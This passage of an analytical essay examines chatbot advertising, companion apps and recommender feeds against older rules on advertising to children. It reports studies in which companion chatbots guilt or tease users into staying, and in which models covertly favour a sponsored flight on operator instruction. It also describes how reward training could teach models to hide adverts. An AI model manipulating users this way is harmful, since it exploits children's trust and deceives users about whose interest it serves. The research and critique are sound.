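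The box does fairly well on the trusted-figure criterion, which concerns sellers who borrow trust that their audience cannot set aside. ChatGPT does not recommend the kit, and by default it does not have access to the advertisement. A user can share the advertisement with ChatGPT and ask about it, whereas children could not ask Fred Flintstone about the cereal he advertised. OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence over ChatGPT's reply.

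In March OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of them. The low dismissal rate is hard to interpret because people may leave an advertisement alone when they find it useful, ignore it, or don't realize it is an advertisement.

In September OpenAI began testing advertisements that let users talk to an agent sponsored by a business. A user who clicks on one can start a labelled conversation with the agent, ask it questions and follow a link to the business's website (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the user's earlier one and calls it "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers".

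Everything a Sponsored Agent writes is advertising, so one label can accurately describe the whole conversation. But the user has to remember that label through what may be 20 helpful replies, in the same app that gave independent advice a minute earlier.

### Which users count as children

OpenAI does not show advertisements on accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age users give and, where available, on a model that predicts age from signals such as the times of day a person uses ChatGPT, the topics they discuss and how long the account has existed. Broadcasters in 1981 had no similar way to tell which viewers were children, whereas OpenAI can show an advertisement to a 40-year-old and not to a 10-year-old who asks ChatGPT the same question.

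OpenAI's age prediction will sometimes be wrong. The company earns advertising money from a child it mistakes for an adult, but not from an adult it mistakes for a child. This gives it a financial reason to prefer mistaking children for adults, so a regulator would want to know how often each error occurs.

Logged-out use leaves a larger gap. The original test covered only "logged-in adult users", but the help page now also describes advertisements for logged-out users, and describes those advertisements as appropriate for all audiences. A nine-year-old who opens ChatGPT on a family computer without logging in has no account for OpenAI to identify as a child's. The restriction on content should keep out beer advertisements, but it does not address the American Psychological Association's objection that young children cannot evaluate even an advertisement for a harmless toy.

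Google's general policy allows advertising to teenagers but restricts it. According to *Ad-serving protections for teens*, the company turns off personalized advertising and restricts sensitive ad categories for account holders who are under 18 but above the digital age of consent, the age at which they can agree to a service's use of their data.

Turning off personalization protects a teenager less in a conversation than on an ordinary web page. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that everyone at school has better shoes and asks what to wear to a party on Friday. An advertising system has little need for a profile if it can match advertisements to what the teenager just wrote.

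### A sponsored product in the answer

Google has gone further than OpenAI in moving advertisements into the answer. Its help page *About ads and AI Overviews* says that ads can appear above, below or within the summaries. In AI Mode, a format called Highlighted Answers puts them inside lists of recommendations. In Google's example, reported by Search Engine Journal, a person who wants a language-learning app before a trip may find an advertiser's app among the suggestions. Google promises to label the app as sponsored and adds an AI-generated explanation. Google also shows discounts, called Direct Offers, within AI Mode's answers.

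Some of these advertisements look much like the text around them. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a September test of advertisements that resemble a normal AI Mode answer, with ordinary-looking links below the word "Sponsored". *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended AI Mode advertising to 10 more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

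If AI Mode lists five language apps and labels the third as sponsored, the user learns that the company behind it paid, but not whether the app would have made the list anyway or which app it may have displaced. A suspicious user can still skip it and choose from the other four, so the label is useful as long as nobody paid for those.

A child has to notice an advertising label before it can help. Children often miss advertisements on web pages, and a sponsored link that looks like the rest of a chatbot's answer has even fewer visible signs that it is an advertisement than a typical web advertisement does.

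The AI-generated explanation is more troubling on the trusted-figure criterion. If the same system describes the four independent apps and the paid one in the same calm tone, the advertiser benefits from whatever credibility the system earned by describing the other four, much as it would if a presenter read the commercials between items.

Developers could also blend the advertisement into the answer completely. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) sets out one way to do it:

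1. When a user asks a question, the model sends out two requests at once, one for relevant information and one for sponsors' material that suits the question and the user.
2. The system adds the sponsor's text to the model's input, between tags that mark it as advertising.
3. The model writes a single answer that draws on both.
4. Another short use of the model classifies the user's reaction as acceptance, neutrality or rejection, and developers can use the result as a reward in further training.

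The tags mark the sponsor's text in the input, but the user reads only the answer, where the model may have merged that text with everything else. The reward in the last step is also the same whether users accept a recommendation knowing it is an advertisement or accept it because they don't realize it is one. A model trained on this reward could become better at hiding advertisements even if no developer wanted it to.

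Researchers have already built tools for blending advertisements into answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes PILA, which rewrites a finished answer to include a sponsor without changing the model that wrote it. Another project, NaiAD, supplies 58,999 answers containing advertisements and scores their value to the user separately from their commercial value. Separate scores are a sensible precaution because an answer can be good for the advertiser but bad for the user.

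### A model with instructions to sell

Whoever runs a chatbot can also add a standing instruction to favor certain products. OpenAI prohibits advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers in this way, but many businesses build their own assistants on other companies' models.

Models seem quite willing to follow an operator's instructions to favor a sponsored product. In one study of 23 leading models, the instructions gently favored a sponsored flight, and most of the models recommended it although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study with 12 models, running each 100 times per experiment, and got a result close to the original central estimate.

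It also tested defenses that an ordinary user could manage. The most effective was asking for a table, in about 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations across the 10 open-source models by a factor of 47. A cut of that size would reduce a rate of 70 percent, for example, to about 1.5 percent. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell to zero.

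These experiments tested models, so they show what a chatbot would recommend, not what a customer would buy. The table's success is still informative because a table of fares gives the customer the kind of comparison that Keppel's young buyers often lacked. But the customer has to think of asking for one, and a child who trusts the chatbot has no reason to.

A chatbot that steers users in this way without telling them fails the separation criterion, even if each sentence is accurate. The user sees no label, break or change of tone.

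### Whether people notice

There is less evidence on users than on models. According to *LLMAdBench*, a 2025 study found that users often failed to recognize personalized advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising. This preference does not prove that the advertisements helped users, since people may simply dislike reading a disclosure. But a company that chose between versions of a chatbot based on users' ratings of the answers could end up choosing the one that hid its advertisements.

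*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 56 percent of whom expected advertisements in chatbot answers within a year. More than a third of the written responses mentioned trust and objectivity. One respondent wrote of hidden advertisements that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". About a fifth of the participants worried that a model might invent facts about the product. The survey was small and did not measure how such advertisements affect people.

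None of these findings shows how well children notice advertising in a chatbot's answers, or how much it changes what people buy. The nearest evidence on the effect of labels is the mixed record of disclosures in other media, such as the notice on YouTube snack promotions. I expect a label in a chatbot to do at least as badly with children as that notice did, because children have usually asked for the chatbot's advice and want to follow it.

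### The adviser as host

A television station could avoid host selling by showing Fred Flintstone's cereal commercial during another programme. A chatbot that advises and sells in the same conversation is both the programme and its host. In that sense its selling is host selling, and there is no other programme to move the commercial to.

The trusted-figure criterion fits Fred better than it fits the chatbot, though, because it covers only trust unrelated to the product. People may trust a chatbot about headphones because it seems to know about headphones, much as they trust a dentist about toothpaste. Read strictly, the criterion would permit a well-informed chatbot to take secret payments.

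A dentist who secretly takes money from a toothpaste company wrongs the patients. They rely on the dentist's knowledge and independence, and the payment removes only the independence. The criterion should therefore also cover sellers who use trust that depends on an independence they don't have. American law can probably reach the same result through the deception test, since hiding a payment is an omission likely to affect what people choose.

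Some children confide in chatbots and think of them as friends. For these children, the original criterion also applies, because a chatbot's kindness about a bad day at school is not evidence that the headphones it advertises are good.

Labels are least useful when the advice and the advertisement are the same sentence. Suppose a 12-year-old asks which guitar to start with, and the chatbot recommends one, saying truthfully that it is small and stays in tune. The guitar's maker has paid for the mention. The chatbot's company could print "Sponsored" beside the guitar's name, and the child might notice and understand the label.

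With the label, the child would know that the advice might be biased, but not which guitar the chatbot would have named without the payment. A television viewer who distrusts a commercial can ignore it and still enjoy the programme, but a child who ignores the sponsored sentence has no advice left. The label may satisfy the separation criterion, but the child can do little with the information.

The company could solve this by having the chatbot give its independent choice first, then the sponsored guitar with a label. That would probably work for many 12-year-olds because it splits the sentence in two, but it also makes the design similar to ChatGPT's box again.

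### One system or separate ones

Judging each design separately may miss how the designs work together. Kopp argues that commercial AI works as a loop with six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, message generation, interaction with the user, and measurement. The system uses what it measures in one sale to improve the next attempt. For example, a 14-year-old might ask a chatbot about running shoes and hesitate over the price. The system infers that price is the obstacle, writes a message about a discount that ends tonight, and records that the message worked, so it can start with the discount next time.

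On this view, conversational systems differ from earlier advertising because they can adjust the appeal while the user is still replying, remember what worked, and personalize how they sell as well as what they sell. They may emphasize a product's scarcity to one user and its popularity among friends to another. Kopp thinks this makes rules written for one layer at a time ineffective. Privacy law, for instance, deals mainly with stored records, but a system can infer a weakness and act on it without keeping a record. A company can also reach teenagers without knowing anyone's age, because software that looks for the people most likely to respond may find them.

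OpenAI says its advertising and its answers are independent. It says the advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT writes. If this is accurate, ChatGPT's ordinary answers lack an essential part of Kopp's loop, because the model that talks to the user is not being used to sell the advertiser's product.

Advertisements do not affect the conversation, but the conversation helps determine which advertisements appear. Past chats and memories can also influence the selection when personalization is on. ChatGPT therefore already combines data collection, profiling, targeting and measurement. Sponsored Agents add generation and interaction, in a labeled conversation that the user has chosen to start. Kopp's account describes the parts of the industry well but is less convincing as a description of what any one chatbot does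 today.

A company could also prevent advertisers from influencing its answers and still train its model in ways that suit advertising in general. The model might learn to end a recipe by asking whether the user needs any equipment, which turns the conversation to shopping and lets the advertising system place ads in it. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

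Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's claim. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages and features, so researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare how often the answers favor advertisers' products. A difference would be evidence against OpenAI's claim. If researchers found none, the model could still have learned during training to encourage purchases, because the same model may serve both kinds of account. A regulator would need to see which replies OpenAI rewarded in training to rule that out.

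## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or confidant, and earn money from them through subscriptions, paid extras and advertisements. All of these tend to bring in more when users stay longer, so a company can profit from keeping people talking even if the chatbot never recommends a product.

Many people say goodbye to these chatbots before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps reply. It first measures how often users say goodbye, which they did in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in just under 12 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. In the longest conversations the share was more than half. A company can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that a user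 is about to leave, and the users who talk most are the most likely to say it.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested Flourish and five other popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

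Leaving out Flourish, the apps answered 37 percent of the goodbyes manipulatively. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The researchers found six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

- complaining that the user is leaving too soon (34 percent of the manipulative replies);
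- suggesting that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes (21 percent);
- pressing the user to answer a question (20 percent);
- hinting at something the user will miss, such as a selfie (16 percent);
- describing the chatbot as holding the user back (13 percent);
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3 percent).

The 37 percent figure gives each app equal weight and comes from short conversations, so it isn't the chance that a typical user will get such a reply. It also doesn't show that the companies wanted these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and some may have made them clingy on purpose. A model trained on users' approval could also learn to produce such replies without anyone intending it.

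Flourish is an example of a companion app that did not discourage users from leaving. But its company had less reason to keep them, since the app carried no advertisements and sold no extras at the time.

### What kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

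| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Jessie needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user owes Jessie an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Jessie has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative reply kept participants chatting longer than the friendly farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five replies, often to protest. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, and neither did guilt, even after the reply that seemed designed to cause it. Guilt may have played no part because the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

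The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent the participant was polite. After Jessie grabbed their arm in a message, one person offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less gentle. One who had just read that Jessie needed them wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

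The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies must have caused the extra time. But that time was short, about 26 seconds for the plea and 82 for "one more thing". The participants also hadn't decided to leave, because the researchers had told them to say goodbye. And a polite person who is told there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is.

In a second experiment with 1,160 adults, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

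In a third study, 1,137 adults read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app and rated the reply. They considered all five manipulative replies more manipulative than a neutral one. The plea raised their average intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale and made them more inclined to warn others about it. The teaser "One more thing" had neither effect, although it had kept people talking the longest. A company that responds to complaints would therefore probably drop pleas and keep teasers.

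All the participants were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest studying adolescents next. Children might be more affected because they have less self-control, or they might only respond more rudely to Jessie.

### What children think a chatbot is

Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) gives figures suggesting that 72 percent of teenagers have used an AI companion and half use one regularly. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 64 percent of American teenagers have used any chatbot. The surveys must have defined their terms differently or asked different teenagers, but both indicate that most teenagers have used a chatbot.

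Young children readily attribute a mind to a chatbot. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) describes an experiment in which children made up stories with an AI, with a parent, and with both together. The children attributed feelings, imagination, knowledge and perception to the AI, though less than to their parents. They rated its knowledge and its ability to see and hear fairly highly.

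The research review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) found that children have treated chatbots as friends, parents and even romantic partners. Some explain a chatbot's malfunctions by attributing human thoughts or feelings to it. Some older children notice disclaimers and learn from them what a chatbot can't do, but the review found no sign of this in children at the developmental stage that usually lasts until about age seven.

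Teenagers often know they are talking to an AI. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) quotes one who felt praised and appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini but concluded that it was "just artificial connection" and like talking to a mirror. Another used Character.AI because they had no one else to talk to. Both teenagers chose to write about AI online, so they may not be typical.

A friendly chatbot is no less attractive to people who know it is artificial. *I am here for you* (2025) describes a study that gave adolescents two imaginary conversations about feeling ignored at school. In one, the chatbot sympathized like a friend, while in the other it mentioned that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice. The friendly style appealed to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones.

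### One plea under the older criteria

Suppose a ten-year-old girl tells her companion app that she is going to bed. The app replies with a message that De Freitas and colleagues used in their experiment: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays for another 20 minutes on the app, which is free and shows advertisements.

The trusted-figure criterion fits this case best. The girl trusts the character because it has been kind to her, but its kindness is irrelevant to whether she should stay up. The company earns money from that trust.

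The separation criterion concerns selling. The plea doesn't sell anything, but it fails the criterion if "selling" includes any request that serves the company's commercial interest. Her 20 minutes bring in advertising revenue, and the plea looks just like the character's other messages.

Under *Keppel*, the question is whether her inability to judge a bargain led her to accept a worse one. She gives up sleep for more conversation, which she may enjoy, and because she believes she is sparing the character a lonely night. The second benefit does not exist, because the program does nothing between messages. This makes it a small but bad bargain of the kind the Court described.

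In 1978, FTC staff argued that commercials deceive young children by not disclosing their purpose. A companion chatbot's plea for a child to stay doesn't disclose its purpose either, and it adds the claim that the character needs her. An ordinary ten-year-old might well believe this, and it would affect what she does. American regulators therefore have a fairly good case under the modern deception test, which does not require proof of harm. The unfairness test is less promising because it requires a substantial injury, and staying up late once is hardly that.

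Under Quebec's approach, the test would be the audience, which here is one ten-year-old. But a rule based only on audience would treat the character's plea the same as its help with fractions. For companion chatbots, such a rule would amount to keeping children off them.

The European ban on telling children to buy things doesn't cover a chatbot saying "Please don't leave", and the AI Act would require significant harm. An authority might be able to show such harm if the chatbot said this every night for a year.

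The recognition criterion is the hardest to apply. The girl will almost certainly notice that the message is meant to make her stay, so in one sense she recognizes the influence. But she will probably think that the character wants her to stay, and not think of the company.

### Feelings and money

A child can know that a chatbot is a machine and still believe that it gets lonely. Even if she knows it has no feelings, she may not realize that someone earns money when she keeps talking to it.

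When the character pleads with the girl to stay, her belief that it has feelings matters more than whether she knows that a company profits. If she thinks the character will suffer, learning about the profit gives her little reason to leave, just as a child who believes that a puppy is starving will want to feed it regardless of who gets the money.

A reply such as "one more thing" appeals to curiosity rather than sympathy, so it can work even on someone who is certain that the chatbot feels nothing. It would help them to know that the company gains from their curiosity and that there may be no secret to hear. This knowledge is close to an understanding of selling intent, and a child could lack it long after learning that the chatbot is a program.

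To test children's understanding fairly, researchers would show them a chatbot's plea to stay, then ask both whether the character will be sad if they leave and who is better off if they stay.

A child who answers both questions correctly might still not leave. The adults in the experiment knew that Jessie was an AI, yet more than half of those who replied to the plea did so politely. They seem to have followed the usual manners for saying goodbye, though they had no reason to, and so came close to failing the use criterion.

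### Inquiries, lawsuits and a bankruptcy

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to young people and how they make money from users' engagement. A year later it confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC, says neither broadcaster described the specific conduct under investigation.

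The FTC has also proposed a policy on "steering", which means training a model towards goals that its users don't expect. According to Keith Fentonmiller's critical Techdirt article, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), the proposal treats steering as probably deceptive unless the developer clearly discloses it. The theory is that people expect accurate answers from a product sold as helpful. Fentonmiller compares the plan to the 1978 children's advertising proposal and argues that the new policy would punish editorial choices that the First Amendment protects.

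A companion app tuned to prolong conversations seems a natural target for such a policy. But its users want company more than accuracy, so the FTC would have to argue that they also expect a companion to let them end a conversation.

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI responded that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits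 from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

This argument is a version of the trusted-figure criterion. But the states rely on grave injuries, including suicides, as well as on the false friendship, so even if they win, the judgments may offer little guidance on a chatbot that only keeps children up late.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

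Character.AI may have a new owner before anyone settles what its characters are allowed to say. A wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide, and several states then began investigating its maker, Character Technologies. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the product had more than 20 million monthly users.

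The company had already restricted minors' access to some of its chatbot features. In a notice to the bankruptcy court, 40 attorneys general objected that these limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November the dispute had moved to users' conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* explains that users talk with characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. A buyer could learn from this archive which replies had kept people talking.

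### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

California has tried a gentler remedy in a 2025 law, SB 243. Companies must tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and must periodically repeat this and remind them to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The law also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

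SB 243 required a reminder at least every three hours of continuing conversation. Bay City News reports that users spend an average of 93 minutes a day with chatbots, so many would never see one.

More frequent reminders might not help. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study technology and health, argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding tends to create closeness, a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that reminders could also distress people. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius's article is a commentary, and according to Michigan State University (2026), they urge researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and what wording works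 best.

At least one experiment suggests the opposite. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes research in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person. Both findings could be true, since most people may open up more to a human, while those who seek out a companion app may prefer not to. Neither finding directly shows whether a reminder makes it easier for users to end a conversation.

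The reminders share a weakness with the networks' television separators, which often looked like part of the programme. A child may take a reminder as part of the conversation if the character delivers it in its own affectionate voice. A separate screen in plain words would probably be clearer, as a stop sign was on television.

Many teenagers already know that the chatbot is an AI, so even a clear reminder gives them no new information. The reminder also leaves out that the company gains when they stay, and children under seven may not understand it at all. A more useful notice, shown when the user says goodbye, might read: "This character will not miss you. The company earns more if you stay." Companies would hate this notice, and some lonely teenagers might find it cruel, so somebody should test it before a legislature requires it.

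### Limits on use, and what they cost

Opponents of stronger rules argue that such rules would cut young people off from useful tools. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records Governor Gavin Newsom's veto. He was concerned that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely.

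The concern is reasonable, because a developer can rarely prove that a language model will never produce a forbidden reply, and the cautious response is to exclude children altogether. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and a teenager with nobody else to talk to would lose something by being excluded. Still, a companion app may not be the best help for such a teenager, and its maker should not be free to exploit the loneliness.

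In September 2026 Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

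With a time limit, as with the old limits on advertising minutes, nobody has to decide whether a particular message is manipulative. A time limit also shares their drawback, because it cuts off a good conversation about homework as readily as a bad one and lets the character plead with the user to stay until the time runs out.

The law can also affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults may therefore have to prove their age or accept a child's limits.

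A rule could say that once a user says they are leaving, the chatbot may say goodbye but may not give them a reason to stay. This would take nothing useful away from anybody. A regulator could check compliance as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending each app a few hundred farewells and reading the replies. The rule would need an exception for a goodbye that sounds like a suicide note, because the chatbot should then offer help. It would also have to cover notifications. Otherwise, the company could send a message to the user's phone ten minutes later saying that the character misses them.

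## Recommender feeds that learn what keeps young people watching

A companion chatbot can plead with a user who says goodbye, but a video app hardly needs to, because the next video starts before the user has decided whether to leave. Nobody asks the user to stay, and the video's creator may not know that a 13-year-old is watching it at midnight. The app's recommender system showed the video because it had the highest score.

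### How a feed turns watching into predictions

An engagement-optimised feed shows each user the items with the highest scores, then learns from how the user responds. To score an item, it multiplies the predicted chance of each kind of response by a weight and adds up the results.

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of user response, including whether someone would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

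Suppose an app gives 5 points for finishing a video, 2 for a like and 3 for a comment. It has three videos to offer a 13-year-old girl who is learning the guitar.

| Video | Chance she finishes it | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score | Does she want more like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl cries because her friends have dropped her | 80% | 10% | 10% | 4.50 | No |
| Goal of the week | 50% | 20% | 2% | 2.96 | Doesn't mind |
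| Guitar lesson | 30% | 40% | 5% | 2.45 | Yes |

The app first shows a clip of a crying girl. The viewer watches to the end to find out whether the girl's friends apologize, and the system raises its estimate of how likely the viewer is to finish similar clips. It learns nothing about whether the viewer would finish a guitar lesson, because it didn't show her one. Real systems can reduce this problem by showing some lower-scoring items.

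Ranking the videos by what she says she wants would reverse the order. The system correctly predicted that she was most likely to finish the sad clip, but the company had set it to treat finishing a video as a sign of wanting it. If a like were worth 10 points and finishing only 1, the guitar lesson would come first with 4.45 points. Someone at the company chose the weights that produced the original ranking, although nobody there decided to show her sad clips.

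### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far a real feed departs from what its users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the engagement-based feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order, rated the emotions in them, and said whether they wanted to see posts like them.

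Posts in the engagement feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a typical post from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 68th percentile. They also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because contented users seemed more likely to come back.

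Users wanted the posts in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. But they wanted the feed's political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. People can therefore spend more time on a feed even if they only slightly prefer its posts.

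The researchers then ranked each person's posts by that person's own answers. The resulting feed had less anger, sadness and hostility between political groups, but mostly because the ranking removed posts from the other side. The hostility towards opponents remained. The researchers also had only about 20 posts per person to rank, far fewer than a platform has.

### Test accounts and real children

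The audit covered adults only, but test accounts provide some evidence about children. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research by the human rights group Amnesty International on TikTok's "For You" feed. In some cases, a child's test account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

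These tests show what the feed can offer an account that responds to sad videos, but not how many children use it that way or how the videos affect them. A similar, widely held belief that YouTube's recommendations led users to extreme political channels turned out to be too simple. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that users often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

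That explanation fits TikTok less well, because its feed relies heavily on videos from accounts the user doesn't follow. Still, test accounts don't have moods or get bored, so researchers could learn more by asking teenagers to rate both the videos their own feeds had picked and a comparison set, as the Twitter study did with adults.

### Feeds that change what people want

A recommender system can also raise engagement by changing the viewer. If a week of sad clips leaves the girl gloomier, she may finish more of them. A system that optimizes only for her next response could have this effect by accident. One trained to maximize her viewing over several months could learn to do it systematically, because videos that change her tastes now would increase her viewing later.

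Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Before a company releases a recommender, their method estimates how it would change users' preferences. The method then compares those changes with "safe shifts", such as the changes random recommendations would have caused, and penalizes the system for departing from them. In simulations, penalized systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalized ones.

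The method relies on a model of how people choose, since nobody can observe a preference directly. A safe shift is also hard to define for a child, because a 12-year-old's tastes ought to change. If the standard were the child's original preferences, getting a football fan interested in astronomy would count as a fault in the feed.

Researchers have since looked for signals of what people value on reflection. In 2024, Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed learning this from when users return to a platform. That is sensible for adults who return because they enjoyed themselves, but it could give a wrong picture of what a teenager values if they return out of compulsion.

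There is less evidence of lasting change in real users. In a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months. But a 13-year-old's idea of how a body should look may be easier to change than an adult's opinion of the opposing political party.

### No message to understand

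Most of the criteria from children's advertising concern whether an audience understands an advertising message, and a feed may contain none. The girl in the sad clip isn't selling anything and may have posted it sincerely, so it would be false to label the clip an advertisement. The company's commercial interest in longer viewing affects which video comes next but isn't visible in the video itself. The separation and trusted-figure criteria therefore apply mostly when the feed shows an actual advertisement.

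One could extend the recognition criterion to ask whether viewers know that lingering on one sad clip will bring more. Many teenagers probably know this, but it helps them less than knowing what a commercial is for, because the clip contains no claim for them to be skeptical of.

The use criterion works better because researchers can test whether people do what they had decided to do. They could ask teenagers how long they intend to watch, then give some an endless feed and others a feed that pauses after every ten videos. If the first group exceeded its planned time by much more than the second, the endless design would be a likely cause.

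The worse-bargain criterion from *Keppel* also applies without a message. Viewers give a feed their time, so we can compare what they get in return with what another feed would have given them, much as the Court compared prize candy with candy sold at a fixed price. The Twitter audit offers such a comparison. Adults rated the engagement feed's posts slightly higher overall, which is a difficult result for critics. But they were rating individual posts, and a feed with slightly better posts could still be a worse bargain if people also lose an hour of sleep to it.

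Under the FTC's unfairness test, it also matters whether users could reasonably have avoided the injury. A 15-year-old can close the app, though that takes more self-control late at night. Apps also let users reject a type of video, but *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that people who press "Not interested" under a TikTok video about weight loss may continue to get others on the subject. If the button doesn't work, the case against the company is stronger, because those users tried to avoid the videos and failed. Regulators could check this by pressing the button on a few hundred test accounts and counting how many similar videos followed.

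### A jury in Los Angeles and a judge in New Mexico

American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over social media tend to focus on its design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

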